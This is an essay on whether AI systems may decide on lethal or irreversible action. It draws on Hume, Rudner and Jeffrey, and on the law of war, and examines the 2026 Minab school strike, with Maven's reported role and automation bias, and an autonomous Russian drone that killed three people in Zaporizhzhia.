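# Verified Facts and Human Judgement: Can AI Decide on Lethal or Irreversible Action?

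## What verifying a fact leaves undecided

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can help establish facts on which lives depend, such as whether a face in a video belongs to a certain man, whether missiles are on their way, or whether a patient with a brain injury will recover. Someone must still decide what to do about these facts, and people disagree over whether a machine may do so when the action would be lethal or irreversible. Letting another person or a machine decide is delegation, which goes further than taking information or advice. A decision is irreversible if nobody can undo its main effects once it proves wrong, and killing is the obvious example.

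A report that a man is an enemy commander counts as verified once it has passed whatever check the people relying on it accept, though it can still be false. Verifying it doesn't settle whether to strike him at all, since capturing him might be enough. Nor does it settle when to strike, which matters a great deal if he sleeps in a crowded building and drives to work on an empty road. It also leaves undecided how many other people may die for the sake of killing him, and who has the standing to give the order. More facts help with some of these questions. A drone can count the people in the building, but deciding how many deaths would be too many requires weighing the reasons for and against this strike in these circumstances. When writers ask for human judgement, they mean, or ought to mean, that a person does this weighing, which is more than applying a fixed rule or approving a machine's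 output.

### "Ought" does not follow from "is"

The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume described the general problem in *A Treatise of Human Nature*. He noticed that writers on morals begin with observations about God or human affairs, joined by "is" and "is not", and then suddenly every sentence has an "ought" in it. He could not see how the "ought" could be deduced from premises of such a different sort.

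The philosopher Pigden, in *Hume on Is and Ought*, reads this as a point of logic that is close to a truism: the conclusion of a valid argument cannot have content that its premises lack. We cannot derive "we ought to strike him" from "this man is an enemy commander" without adding a premise such as "we ought to strike enemy commanders whenever the law allows it". That premise is a moral claim, which surveillance cannot confirm.

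The logician Arthur Prior pointed out that the slogan is slightly too strong. From "this man is a commander" it follows that either he is a commander or we ought to strike him. But the inference would be just as valid if "we ought to strike him" were replaced with "we ought to spare him". Pigden therefore restates the principle to say that when the premises contain no "ought", any "ought" in the conclusion can be replaced in this way without making the inference invalid.

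Logic alone explains the gap between facts and moral conclusions, because no valid argument can establish anything substantial about a subject its premises never mention. The same is true of tides, which nobody considers a matter of taste. The gap is therefore no evidence that moral claims are arbitrary expressions of approval or disapproval that cannot be true or false. That view, called non-cognitivism, would also explain the gap, but less simply. Hume defined virtue by the approval it produces in a spectator, and he treated which actions produce that approval as a question of fact. Scholars disagree about what he meant. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy*, some take his passage on the gap to deny that moral judgements state facts, while others think it allows a person who already has moral concepts, through feeling, to infer particular moral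 conclusions from factual premises.

Hume's point applies equally to humans and machines. A human officer cannot derive what ought to be done from facts alone either, and a program with a built-in moral premise can reason validly from "the target is a commander" to "strike". The argument establishes that a moral premise is necessary, but it does not settle where that premise should come from or whether anyone can verify it as they would a location.

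### How sure is sure enough

Part of the second input can take the form of numbers. Let p be the probability that the report is true, B the benefit of striking a real commander, C the cost of striking the wrong man, and H the harm to bystanders, who suffer it in either case. Count holding fire as zero. Striking then pays only if

pB − (1 − p)C − H > 0.

Multiplying out and collecting the terms in p gives p(B + C) > C + H, and so

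p > (C + H) / (B + C).

With B = 10 and C = 90 the threshold moves as follows.

| Harm to bystanders (H) | p must exceed | Value of striking if p = 0.97 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 7 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 3 |
| 8 | 0.98 | −1 |
| 15 | 1.05 | −8 |

In the last row, the required probability is above 1, so even certainty would not be enough. This happens whenever H is greater than B. Better intelligence about the man can reduce the chance of killing the wrong person, but the strike will harm the family next door whoever he is. An agency that answers every doubt about such a strike by improving its identification software does not reduce H.

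The middle rows matter because two officers could agree on every fact, including how many bystanders the strike would kill and that p is 0.97, and still give opposite orders. One might weigh those deaths at 4 and order the strike, while the other weighs them at 8 and forbids it. Sharing every sensor feed in the theatre would not settle their disagreement, because it is about how much weight to give the deaths.

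If someone gives the machine B, C and H, it can do the sum faster than either officer, and without tiring. That may be all anyone needs for decisions where the figures are uncontroversial, but it leaves open who should set them. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, a survey of what "meaningful human control" over AI requires, argue that people must define the aims of such systems, from social ethics and the common good, and must keep the final say over high-risk choices. One can accept the first claim and doubt the second. Whoever types in H = 4 has in effect decided many future strikes at once, without seeing any of them, and whether that is worse than deciding them one at a time is in dispute. Training the system on past human decisions instead of explicit figures doesn't avoid the problem. The system will still trade bystanders against military benefit at some rate, but nobody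 will have written that rate down, and auditors will have to infer it from the system's choices.

It is also unclear whether B, C and H can be measured on the same scale. The formula is an instance of what Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, calls the Bayes criterion. Under this criterion, one multiplies the value of each outcome by one's degree of belief in it, adds up the results for each act, and chooses the act with the larger total. Doubling B, C and H together leaves the threshold unchanged, so only their ratios matter. But a ratio of H to B presupposes that a child's death and the removal of a commander can be measured in the same units. Jeffrey thought that whether anyone can justify numerical values for outcomes was an even harder question than whether anyone can justify probabilities, and he declined to take it up. The rule against excessive civilian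 harm raises the same problem in law. *The principle of proportionality*, by the humanitarian organisation Diakonia, describes the rule as among the hardest to apply because it balances "two factors with little relevance to each other".

If there is no common scale, the officer has no number to consult either. People still choose in such cases, and we can always infer a rate of exchange from their choice afterwards, but that doesn't show the rate existed before they chose.

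### Rudner, Jeffrey and the word "confirmed"

The philosopher Richard Rudner thought that investigators already make value judgements when they arrive at p, so their work is less separate from the work of whoever supplies the values than it has seemed so far.

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that value judgments are part of a scientist's job, unlike biases, which a good scientist tries to remove. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses, but no evidence ever completely verifies one. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis has therefore decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We want a much higher probability before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than before accepting that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner also wondered what probability the Manhattan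 Project physicists had demanded for the hypothesis that the first atomic explosion would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, why they had settled on that figure, and whether they had asked themselves the question in this form at all.

The threshold formula illustrates the same point. With no bystanders present and C at 90, the threshold is 0.90, so a p of 0.92 is enough to act on. If C rises to 190, the threshold rises to 0.95 and the same p is no longer enough. Nothing about the man or the evidence has changed, but an analyst who uses "confirmed" to mean "sure enough to strike" can no longer use the word.

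Richard Jeffrey answered that scientists should stop accepting hypotheses and instead report how probable they are. His example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain active virus. A physician must decide whether to give it to a child, and a veterinarian whether to give it to a pet monkey. A scientist who declares the batch safe must pick one standard of evidence for both cases, and any standard that suits the child will be too strict for the monkey. If the scientist gives them both the probability that the batch is safe, each can decide by the stakes of their own case. The same reasoning applies fairly directly to intelligence work. A probability of 0.8 is more than enough to keep a camera on a suspected commander but far too low to justify killing him.

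Rudner anticipated this reply. He argued that to report a probability of 0.8 is to accept the hypothesis that it is 0.8, which again requires a value judgement. Jeffrey responded that it is no more the scientist's job to accept hypotheses about probabilities than to accept any others. But he counted the objection among the weightiest against his own view, alongside the lack of a satisfactory theory of probability and the fact that physics textbooks list Maxwell's equations as laws without giving a degree of confirmation. He allowed that these difficulties might be fatal to his view, but insisted that they could not rescue the view that scientists accept hypotheses. More recently Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees that critics were right to fault Rudner's argument but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers. She argues that these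 scientists must make value judgements for deep-seated pragmatic reasons.

Jeffrey seems the better guide for designing a targeting or diagnostic system, because different users can take the same probability and apply their own stakes to it. But Rudner describes what tends to happen in institutions, where people turn probabilities into definite findings to fit forms and briefings. If a database has a field marked "confirmed", somebody chose the cut-off, and that choice involved a judgement about how bad a mistake would be. The commander who reads the entry may never learn what that judgement was.

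Sometimes nobody can defend any figure for p. For such cases the statistician Abraham Wald proposed the minimax rule, which in its simplest form means choosing the act whose worst outcome is least bad. With H at 4, the worst outcome of striking is −94 and the worst outcome of holding fire is 0, so under this rule one never strikes, however good the evidence. If leaving the man alive could instead lead to an outcome worse than −94, one strikes on even the slightest suspicion. Jeffrey called minimax a counsel of extreme pessimism. He also granted that some occasions call for the greatest possible caution, but admitted that he had no account of which ones do.

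### The value of waiting

Irreversibility is a good candidate for part of that account. Jeffrey remarks that a person who doubts that the ice on a lake will hold can bet a small sum on it, but a skater "cannot arrange to fall in only part way". Likewise, a strike cannot be scaled to match the degree of belief behind it, so often only its timing can be adjusted.

With B still at 10, C at 90 and H at 4, a p of 0.95 is over the threshold of 0.94, and striking now has an expected value of 9.5 − 4.5 − 4 = 1. Suppose that one more hour of watching would establish the man's identity for certain, and that he will still be within reach. The commander would then strike only if he is the right man, and the expected value is 0.95 × (10 − 4) = 5.7. Waiting therefore adds 4.7 to the expected value, even though the evidence was already good enough to act on.

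All of that 4.7 comes from irreversibility. It equals (1 − p)(C + H), the chance of error times what the error destroys. If people could fully undo a mistaken strike, they could strike at once and reverse it if the man turned out to be a schoolteacher. They would expect the same 5.7 as if they had watched for an hour first, so the watching would be worth nothing.

The example overstates the value of waiting in some ways. No real check is perfect, and waiting an hour helps only if the result can change the order. The man may also leave. If the chance that he stays within reach is q, waiting is worth 5.7 × q, which is less than the value of striking now only when q is below about 0.18. On these figures, waiting can be better even when the target will probably get away, though I would guess it doesn't feel that way in an operations room.

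Waiting can also do harm, sometimes irreversibly. If the man is about to order an attack, every minute of watching adds expected harm, and once that harm passes 4.7 per minute the commander should strike at once, even if the target is certain to stay put. Warheads in flight land whether or not anyone has finished checking. A hospital that keeps a patient on life support today can usually withdraw it tomorrow, but a stroke patient whose treatment is delayed loses brain tissue that no later treatment restores. So "wait when in doubt" doesn't work as a general rule, and whoever decides has to consider what each option, including doing nothing, would make impossible later. Fast machines do not settle whether to wait, since a commander can use the minutes they save for a longer look or for more strikes.

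### Three rules of war

The law of war contains a similar duty. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one or that the civilian harm would be excessive, even if the target was verified when the attack was approved. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) text, *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, lists this duty among the precautions. Those who plan or decide on an attack must also do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm, and give warning where circumstances permit.

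The rule of distinction permits attacks only on combatants, civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting, and military objects. Even a true report that a man is an enemy commander does not quite settle whether he may be attacked, because the Protocol forbids attacking a commander who has surrendered or lies unconscious from his wounds. Where there is doubt whether a person is a civilian, the attacker must treat him as one. The threshold formula contains no such presumption. If B is 90, C is 10 and there are no bystanders, the formula supports striking at any p above 0.10. It can therefore support an attack on a man who is very probably a civilian, which the law forbids regardless of the calculation.

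Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck (2012), in *Proportionality in Attack (Rule 14)*, find that state practice has made this rule customary law in both civil wars and wars between states. The rule compares expected civilian harm with anticipated military advantage, but the treaty gives no ratio, and "excessive" need not mean "greater". According to the report of an ICRC expert meeting, incidental civilian harm is lawful only if the attacker took all feasible precautions and did not expect excessive harm, and doubts about particular attacks arise regularly. None of the three rules requires an attack, so a commander who has satisfied them all is permitted to strike but still has to decide whether to do so.

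### What "can AI decide?" might mean

A person who asks whether AI can decide on a strike may be asking about competence, meaning whether the machine would choose well by whatever standard we apply to a good officer. That question is partly empirical, and the answer can change with the next model. The person may instead be asking about permissibility, meaning whether law and morality allow people to hand over such a decision. A third possibility is that the question concerns authority, which includes whether the machine's choice counts as an order and who answers for the result.

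Good judgement, authority and permissibility don't always go together. A retired general watching the video feed may judge better than the captain on duty, but he cannot order the strike and she can, even when she is exhausted and judging badly. A parliament could pass a statute giving a program the power to order strikes. That would settle the program's authority under that country's law, but not whether it was right to pass the statute. Evidence that a machine outperforms officers therefore bears on whether letting it order strikes is permissible, perhaps heavily, but doesn't decide the question.

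American policy is mainly about authority. The Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it makes the people who authorise, direct or operate the weapons responsible for following the law of war. How much judgement is appropriate remains open. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* quotes a 2018 government paper that calls the word "appropriate" "flexible". A Senate committee's draft defence bill for 2027 would also require "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

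Engineers and lawyers often describe the same arrangements by where the person stands relative to a "loop" of finding, choosing and attacking a target. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves the particular action. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself, but a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, nobody approves the particular action or stands ready to stop it. A decision-support system finds or ranks targets but leaves the formal decision to a person, so it keeps a human in the loop by design. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* explains that the Pentagon's categories match these only roughly. Its "semi-autonomous" weapons attack only targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected, which is close to "in the loop", and its "operator-supervised" weapons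 are close to "on the loop". An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention.

The labels "in the loop" and "on the loop" describe what a weapon is allowed to do as much as what it can do. Anduril has marketed its Altius drone, which can carry out a whole mission by itself, as having an operator on the loop. Yet Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must make the final decision on whether to attack. The same aircraft could fit either label, depending on what its owners let it do.

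Even when a human approves an attack, the situation can change before it happens. Just Security describes a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a formation of enemy tanks spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The commander approved an attack on the formation, but it is unclear whether that approval covers a search for individual tanks that may have been part of it, or whether the commander is responsible for what the swarm then hits.

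## The Minab school strike: a target approved on outdated information

On 28 February 2026, American officers acting on information that was years out of date approved a missile strike that destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The strike came on a Saturday morning, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran. About 260 pupils were present, according to Bo (2026) in *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran*. Iranian officials told Reuters (2026) that two missiles hit the school in quick succession. The school stood on the same block as a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces.

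The missiles appear to have hit what the officers aimed at. A United Nations fact-finding mission rejected the idea that an attack on the base had gone astray, according to *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026). The preliminary American findings, which The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March, also describe a mistake in choosing the target.

Counts of the dead range from 156 to 182. The lowest comes from Minab's prosecutor, who said 120 of the dead were pupils, while the UN mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children. Shalev's *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (2026) gives both counts. Iranian officials told The New York Times that at least 175 people had died. The highest count comes from Iranian state media, which listed 168 children and 14 teachers, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*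 (2026). The meaning of the figure 168 may have changed between reports, because a UN communication in July used it for all the dead, not only the children.

### How a school stayed on the target list

The school building had once been part of the base. Satellite images show that a fence separating it from the base went up between 2013 and 2016. By the time of the strike, the nearby watchtowers were gone, and the school had three public entrances, blue and pink walls, and a sports field painted on the asphalt. A play area is visible on Google Earth as early as 2017, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

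The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps the American military develop targets, still labeled the school as a military building when it passed its data to Central Command, the headquarters running the war. Officers there used the data to set the strike's coordinates. People briefed on the investigation told The New York Times that many officers would have been responsible for checking the data, and that investigators did not yet know whether the DIA had newer information.

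At least one analyst had noticed the change and made a note of it in a digital intelligence tool in 2019, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises reporting by the Los Angeles Times. That tool had no link to the official target database, a 1980s system that still relies heavily on manual data entry and whose automated replacement is years late. Other people reviewed the building several times after it became a school, but none of them corrected the entry.

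Officials had later chances to catch the mistake. When the DIA's data is old, intelligence officers are supposed to update it with imagery from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. Commanders can also request "target vetting", an optional check on the underlying intelligence, but it remains unclear whether anyone did so here. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Three sources told CNN, as summarised by The New Arab, that the Pentagon's own target-development software displayed repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency".

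### "Verified" as a status

The database entry for the building was presumably correct when it was made. It became false when the school moved in, but nobody updated it, and the officers who used it still treated it as established. In such a system, "verified" means that a claim once passed a checking process. Unless the organisation sets an expiry date, the claim can keep that status for decades after it stops being true. According to The Decoder, some of the American target data for Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old.

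The claim can seem more credible as more people approve it, even if none of them adds evidence. Suppose that three reviewers each miss one false entry in ten. If they work independently, from different sources, all three will miss the same false entry only once in a thousand times. If they all consult the same old record, they will all miss the same false entries, and the second and third reviews will catch nothing the first missed. An officer who sees three signatures can't tell whether the reviews were independent.

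The American military had made this kind of mistake before. In 1999, during the Kosovo war, the CIA, using outdated maps, identified the Chinese embassy in Belgrade as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed the CIA had verified the site, and the airstrike killed three Chinese citizens. George Tenet, the CIA's director, later told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because his work force was "spread thin".

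### The inquiries

An initial military review had concluded by early March that American forces were probably responsible. The Pentagon then opened a formal investigation, which Michigan Public (2026) reported would take months and include interviews with everyone involved, from the planners to those who carried out the strike. President Trump at first blamed Iran, but by June he was saying that "mistakes are made", according to *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes* (Lotz, 2026). Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, came about as close to an admission as any official has when he told a House committee in May that the attack "correlated" with an American strike.

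In July a group of Democratic senators demanded the findings within a week but did not get them (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Bloomberg reported in October that senior Pentagon officials planned to withhold the findings until after the midterm elections, and on 23 October the Pentagon had still announced no release date (EconoTimes, 2026, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*). Yet one of CNN's sources said that officials "knew within days" how the mistake had happened. Most of the public account of the chain of errors therefore comes from anonymous sources, some of whom may have reasons to prefer one culprit to another.

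On 17 September, the UN mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had carried out the strike, that it had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that the attack was a war crime. News reports differ on which war crime the mission meant. Lotz says it was launching an indiscriminate attack, while EconoTimes says it was attacking a civilian object. The mission asked the US government for information and received no reply.

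### Did AI contribute?

The argument about AI mostly concerns the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system made by Palantir. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that Maven combines satellite and drone images, radar signals and intercepted communications into a single picture of the battlefield. It can also list possible targets, rank them, and propose which unit should attack and with what weapons. Maven has included Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, since late 2024. Anthropic later fell out with the Pentagon over military uses of its models.

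Officials told The New York Times that the error looked like an ordinary human one and that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) supports this view, citing sources who say that the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets. The Minab compound would have been a "deliberate" target, which people choose in advance, and it had probably been on a list for years, one that the military compiled over decades. Human reviewers would have looked at it again in the last day or two before the strike, but they would have had little reason to doubt the entry unless they compared new images with old ones. Albergotti adds that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since a simple internet search could have turned up the school.

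Bloomberg's later reporting, which EconoTimes summarises, makes that last claim harder to accept. People involved in the internal review told Bloomberg that the records still listed the school as an IRGC facility and that Maven then included it among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day. They also said that some Central Command staff had put too much confidence in Maven's recommendations. On this account, Maven passed on an error that could still have been human in origin. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Opinio Juris, 2026) similarly argues that AI may not have created the faulty intelligence, but that such systems can amplify existing failures. This seems the most plausible reading of the present evidence, though it depends on Bloomberg's unnamed sources being right.

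Others think the military used too little automation, or the wrong sort. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that software could compare target lists with public services such as Google Maps and flag anything odd for a person to examine. Central Command has since worked with Palantir and the Pentagon's Maven office on dozens of changes that let Maven reassess old intelligence and flag inconsistencies, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting. Maven still cannot correct the official database by itself, so a false entry can remain there until a person changes it.

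Such a cross-check would very likely have caught the school, which was visible from space and listed in Iranian business directories. But if CNN's sources are right, the software had already warned people that the intelligence was old, and they went ahead with the strike. Another warning would help only if someone had to resolve it before a strike could proceed.

Albergotti also compares military AI to self-driving cars, which he says have fewer fatal accidents than human drivers, even though the public reacts more strongly to each one. Similar figures for targeting would be useful, but the little evidence available doesn't favour the comparison. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, examined early American use of Maven in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced civilian harm. That was an older system in a different kind of war, so the finding is weak evidence of what a well-designed cross-check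 could do now.

### Eighty-six seconds

Critics of Maven worry most about its speed. The White House said American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war. Admiral Cooper said this speed was an advantage because it let commanders decide faster than the enemy could react. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a London research institute, warned that automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, could make human approval "a mere formality".

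Maven reportedly suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. A single reviewer working all 24 hours would have had about 86 seconds for each, and ten reviewers splitting the targets would have had about 14 minutes for each. The average over the 38 days was lower, at about 342 targets a day.

| Reviewers working in parallel | Time per target at 1,000 a day | Time per target at 342 a day |
|---|---|---|
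| 1 | 86 seconds | 4.2 minutes |
| 10 | 14 minutes | 42 minutes |
| 84 | 2 hours | 5.9 hours |

These figures assume that reviewers work nonstop, that every target gets the same amount of time, that one person does the whole check, and that all checking happens on the day of the strike. They also assume that a person must review every suggestion, although commanders may have discarded many at a glance. Nobody has published how many reviewers Central Command had. With eight-hour shifts, giving each of 1,000 targets two hours would take 250 people. That is a lot, but The New York Times reports that the DIA and its sister agency for imagery have dozens or even hundreds of analysts at the military's regional and other commands.

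The assumption about the day of the strike matters most for Minab. The building had been in the database for more than a decade and could not move. Spending two hours on each of 1,000 fixed targets would take one analyst 2,000 hours, or about a working year. But the database surely holds many more sites than appeared on the first day's list, and analysts can't know years ahead which ones a commander will want. Iran's navy had also been a low priority for the DIA, which paid more attention to Iranian missiles, China and North Korea. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran the Pentagon's Maven project, called targeting a moribund career field and said he could barely find people for it in 2017.

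The tempo of the campaign explains less about Minab than the critics suggest, because the neglect began years before the war. Tempo still mattered there, since the final review was the last chance to notice that the entry was old. It would matter more for a target that software had found that morning, because the 86 seconds might be the only time a person looked at it.

Witnesses told Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control, Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. The Minab strike gives their view some support. The Pentagon insists that human commanders decide on every strike, and the retired general David Petraeus has said he believes a person made the final decision in this one. If so, having a human in the loop made no difference, because that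 person was apparently relying on the same false entry as everyone else.

### An acceptable chance of error

Better verification would have prevented this strike. Military experts told Albergotti that planners would have taken the building off the list if anyone had identified it as a school. The decision did not require weighing a commander's death against his neighbours' lives, and two officers with different values would have given the same order once they knew the facts. The strike therefore does not by itself show that people must keep such decisions from machines. A person made this terrible decision using a false record, and a machine might well have spared the school if its record had been correct. The strike also does not show that machines would decide well, since Maven apparently recommended the site.

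But someone also had to decide how old a record could be before it needed another look, and better imagery can't settle that question. Suppose, for illustration, that 2 per cent of the sites on a list change their use each year. An entry that was certainly true when an analyst made it is still true after t years with probability 0.98^t. After seven years, the reported age of the imagery in this case, the probability is about 0.87. On the figures used earlier for the commander, a strike needs a probability above 0.90 even with no bystanders, and the entry drops below that in its sixth year. An officer who strikes on the seven-year-old entry without checking it again has accepted a 13 per cent chance of error, even if nobody has calculated it. This is Rudner's argument about accepting hypotheses, applied to a database entry.

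Rechecking would have risked little by comparison. A commander who waits may lose track of a moving person, but a building stays in place, so analysts could have checked it again at any time before the war. Even on the first day, planners could have struck the rest of the base and left one doubtful building for later.

The law also treats failing to check a target as a choice for which people can be held responsible. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify a target, and Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) concludes that the reported findings show a violation "that cannot be boiled down to a blameless mistake". Bo explains that failing to take precautions is not in itself a war crime, but a gross failure to verify can be evidence that the attackers knowingly accepted the risk of hitting civilians. Planners can choose which datasets a system like Maven uses and have it flag old ones,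 so she argues that if they fed it outdated data, failing to configure it properly would itself breach the duty to take precautions.

It is harder to say who accepted the risk at Minab. A senior officer may have knowingly accepted some unchecked entries for the sake of the opening attack, or each person in a long series may have assumed that someone else had checked them. The Pentagon's investigators have presumably asked about this, since they set out to interview everyone from the planners down.

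## The Zaporizhzhia drone: choosing a target without an operator

At Minab, people had at least put the building on a list. On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone killed three people near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine, and investigators there concluded that nobody had picked the exact object it was meant to hit. Kramer (2026) gives their account in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*. Operators programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station. Once it was close, onboard software would choose what to strike, most likely propane tanks, which its makers had trained it to recognise.

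The drone never got that far, because it failed to steer round a building near the station, hit a wall and exploded. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) names the dead as Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. The crash was a steering failure, and a drone with a human pilot can also hit a wall. The deaths therefore don't show that the software mistook one thing for another. It may have recognised the tanks correctly, or never had them in view.

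Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, told Kramer that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* that experts believe these are the first deaths of any kind that Russia has inflicted without a human in the loop.

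### What the wreckage can establish

The drones had video cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), the one that killed the three was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting radio signals. This is good evidence that nobody was steering them by radio, but it is weak evidence about who chose the target, because a drone flying to preset coordinates doesn't need such an antenna either.

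Investigators also found stored images of the terrain, which helped the drone navigate by letting it compare its camera images with known landmarks. The main evidence that the software chose the target is code that officials say showed which kinds of object the drone had been trained to recognise and attack. Investigators could read the code because nobody had encrypted the onboard computer, a Jetson Orin made by the American chip company Nvidia that costs a few hundred dollars. Bondar calls the Nvidia module "the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. The code seems better proof, since a module like this can do other jobs. In August, Ukrainian military intelligence reported finding the same module in a new Russian cruise missile.

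The only public description of that code comes from the officials, who belong to one side in the war. They showed reporters the debris of two drones, and Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the modules were its own. But Meduza points out that the published report does not include the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Accounts also differ on where the readable module came from. Kramer says it came from the attack, while The Insider describes modules from the wreckage of other drones.

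Still, the account is coherent. Ukraine had found similar wreckage before 6 July, with a camera and a minicomputer but no antenna, and says that Russia has been testing these drones over Zaporizhzhia since May. Drones of this type probably choose their own final targets, though it is somewhat less certain that this one was set up to do so. Because it hit the wall first, we can only guess from its code what it would have chosen.

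### From guidance to selection

Most earlier drones either flew to set coordinates or had a pilot who steered by radio or fibre-optic cable. Both armies then added software for the "last mile". The pilot picks out a truck on a screen, and the software locks on and finishes the approach. This is guidance, because a person has already chosen the truck. In target selection, people choose only the place and the type of target, and the software chooses which particular one to attack.

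| Type of weapon | What people settle | What the software settles |
|---|---|---|
| Preset coordinates | The exact spot | At most, the route |
| "Last mile" guidance | The particular object | The final approach |
| Selection | The area and the kind of object | Which object to hit, and when |

A drone that selects its own target doesn't need a pilot, which is a military advantage in Ukraine, where drone pilots have become prime targets. It can also hit an object that is slightly away from its mapped position, which a weapon flying to fixed coordinates can't do.

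The line between guidance and selection is less sharp than it looks in the table, because how much people have delegated depends on how many objects in the area fit the description. If the area is a single petrol station with one row of tanks, naming the area and the kind of object comes close to naming the tank. The same software, given an hour to search a whole district, could choose among hundreds of objects that no planner has ever seen. At Zaporizhzhia, there were probably few matching objects.

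This may be why two Ukrainian experts described the same machine so differently. Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the city's air defences, told Kramer that "machines are making decisions to strike". Vadym Kushnikov, a drone specialist at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, called the drone "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects". Both descriptions can be right, because the software would have chosen which tank to hit, but only from a very small set of options that people had drawn up.

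### Recognising a tank and deciding to attack it

Engineers can verify that software recognizes a propane tank by showing it thousands of pictures, counting its mistakes, and requiring a certain level of confidence before it acts. Whether the drone may attack the tank now, with people nearby, is a different kind of question. The answer depends on whether the tank serves any military purpose, who is standing beside it, whether a strike at night would work as well, and how many deaths its destruction is worth. As with the commander, counting the people nearby would not settle how many deaths are too many. Nothing in the officials' account of the code suggests that the drone looked for people in order to spare them.

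Local air defence officials say that Russia has been testing these drones on civilian objects, such as pumps and propane tanks at petrol stations, as well as on military recruitment centres. Fuel that supplies an army can be a lawful target, but the rule of distinction forbids attacking the tanks at an ordinary petrol station. Better recognition software could therefore have made things worse by finding more of these tanks to attack. The wrong was in the choice of target type, which people made before the drone took off, and measuring the software's accuracy would not reveal it.

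### Judgement exercised before launch

Defenders of this kind of delegation can answer that people exercised their judgement earlier, when they chose the place, the time and the type of target. The machine carried out their choice, and if they chose badly, they are to blame, as they would be for a badly aimed shell.

The ethicist Wood (2026) develops this answer in detail. He argues against campaigners who demand human control over "individual attacks", a wording used by Richard Moyes of the British group Article 36, who coined the phrase "meaningful human control". Wood calls this demand a ban in disguise. He argues that it would also condemn weapons that few people object to on this ground, since a soldier who lays an anti-tank mine or fires long-range artillery cannot step in at the moment of impact either.

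Control can instead come from limits that people set in advance. Some limits are physical. A drone carrying one grenade cannot bring down a large building, and one with a range of five miles cannot attack a city fifty miles away. Other limits concern where and when the weapon operates, or what its sensors must agree on before it fires. Wood's main example is an anti-tank weapon that detects targets by radar, sound and ground vibrations. It can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. A responsible commander keeps it away from building sites and farmland, or sends it out at night when farmers are in bed. She can also add a camera and require all the sensors to agree, or load a list of markings that the weapon must never attack. Following Sean Welsh, Wood distinguishes the "policy loop", in which people write the rules, from the "firing loop", in which the machine applies them. He thinks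 control depends on people being in the policy loop.

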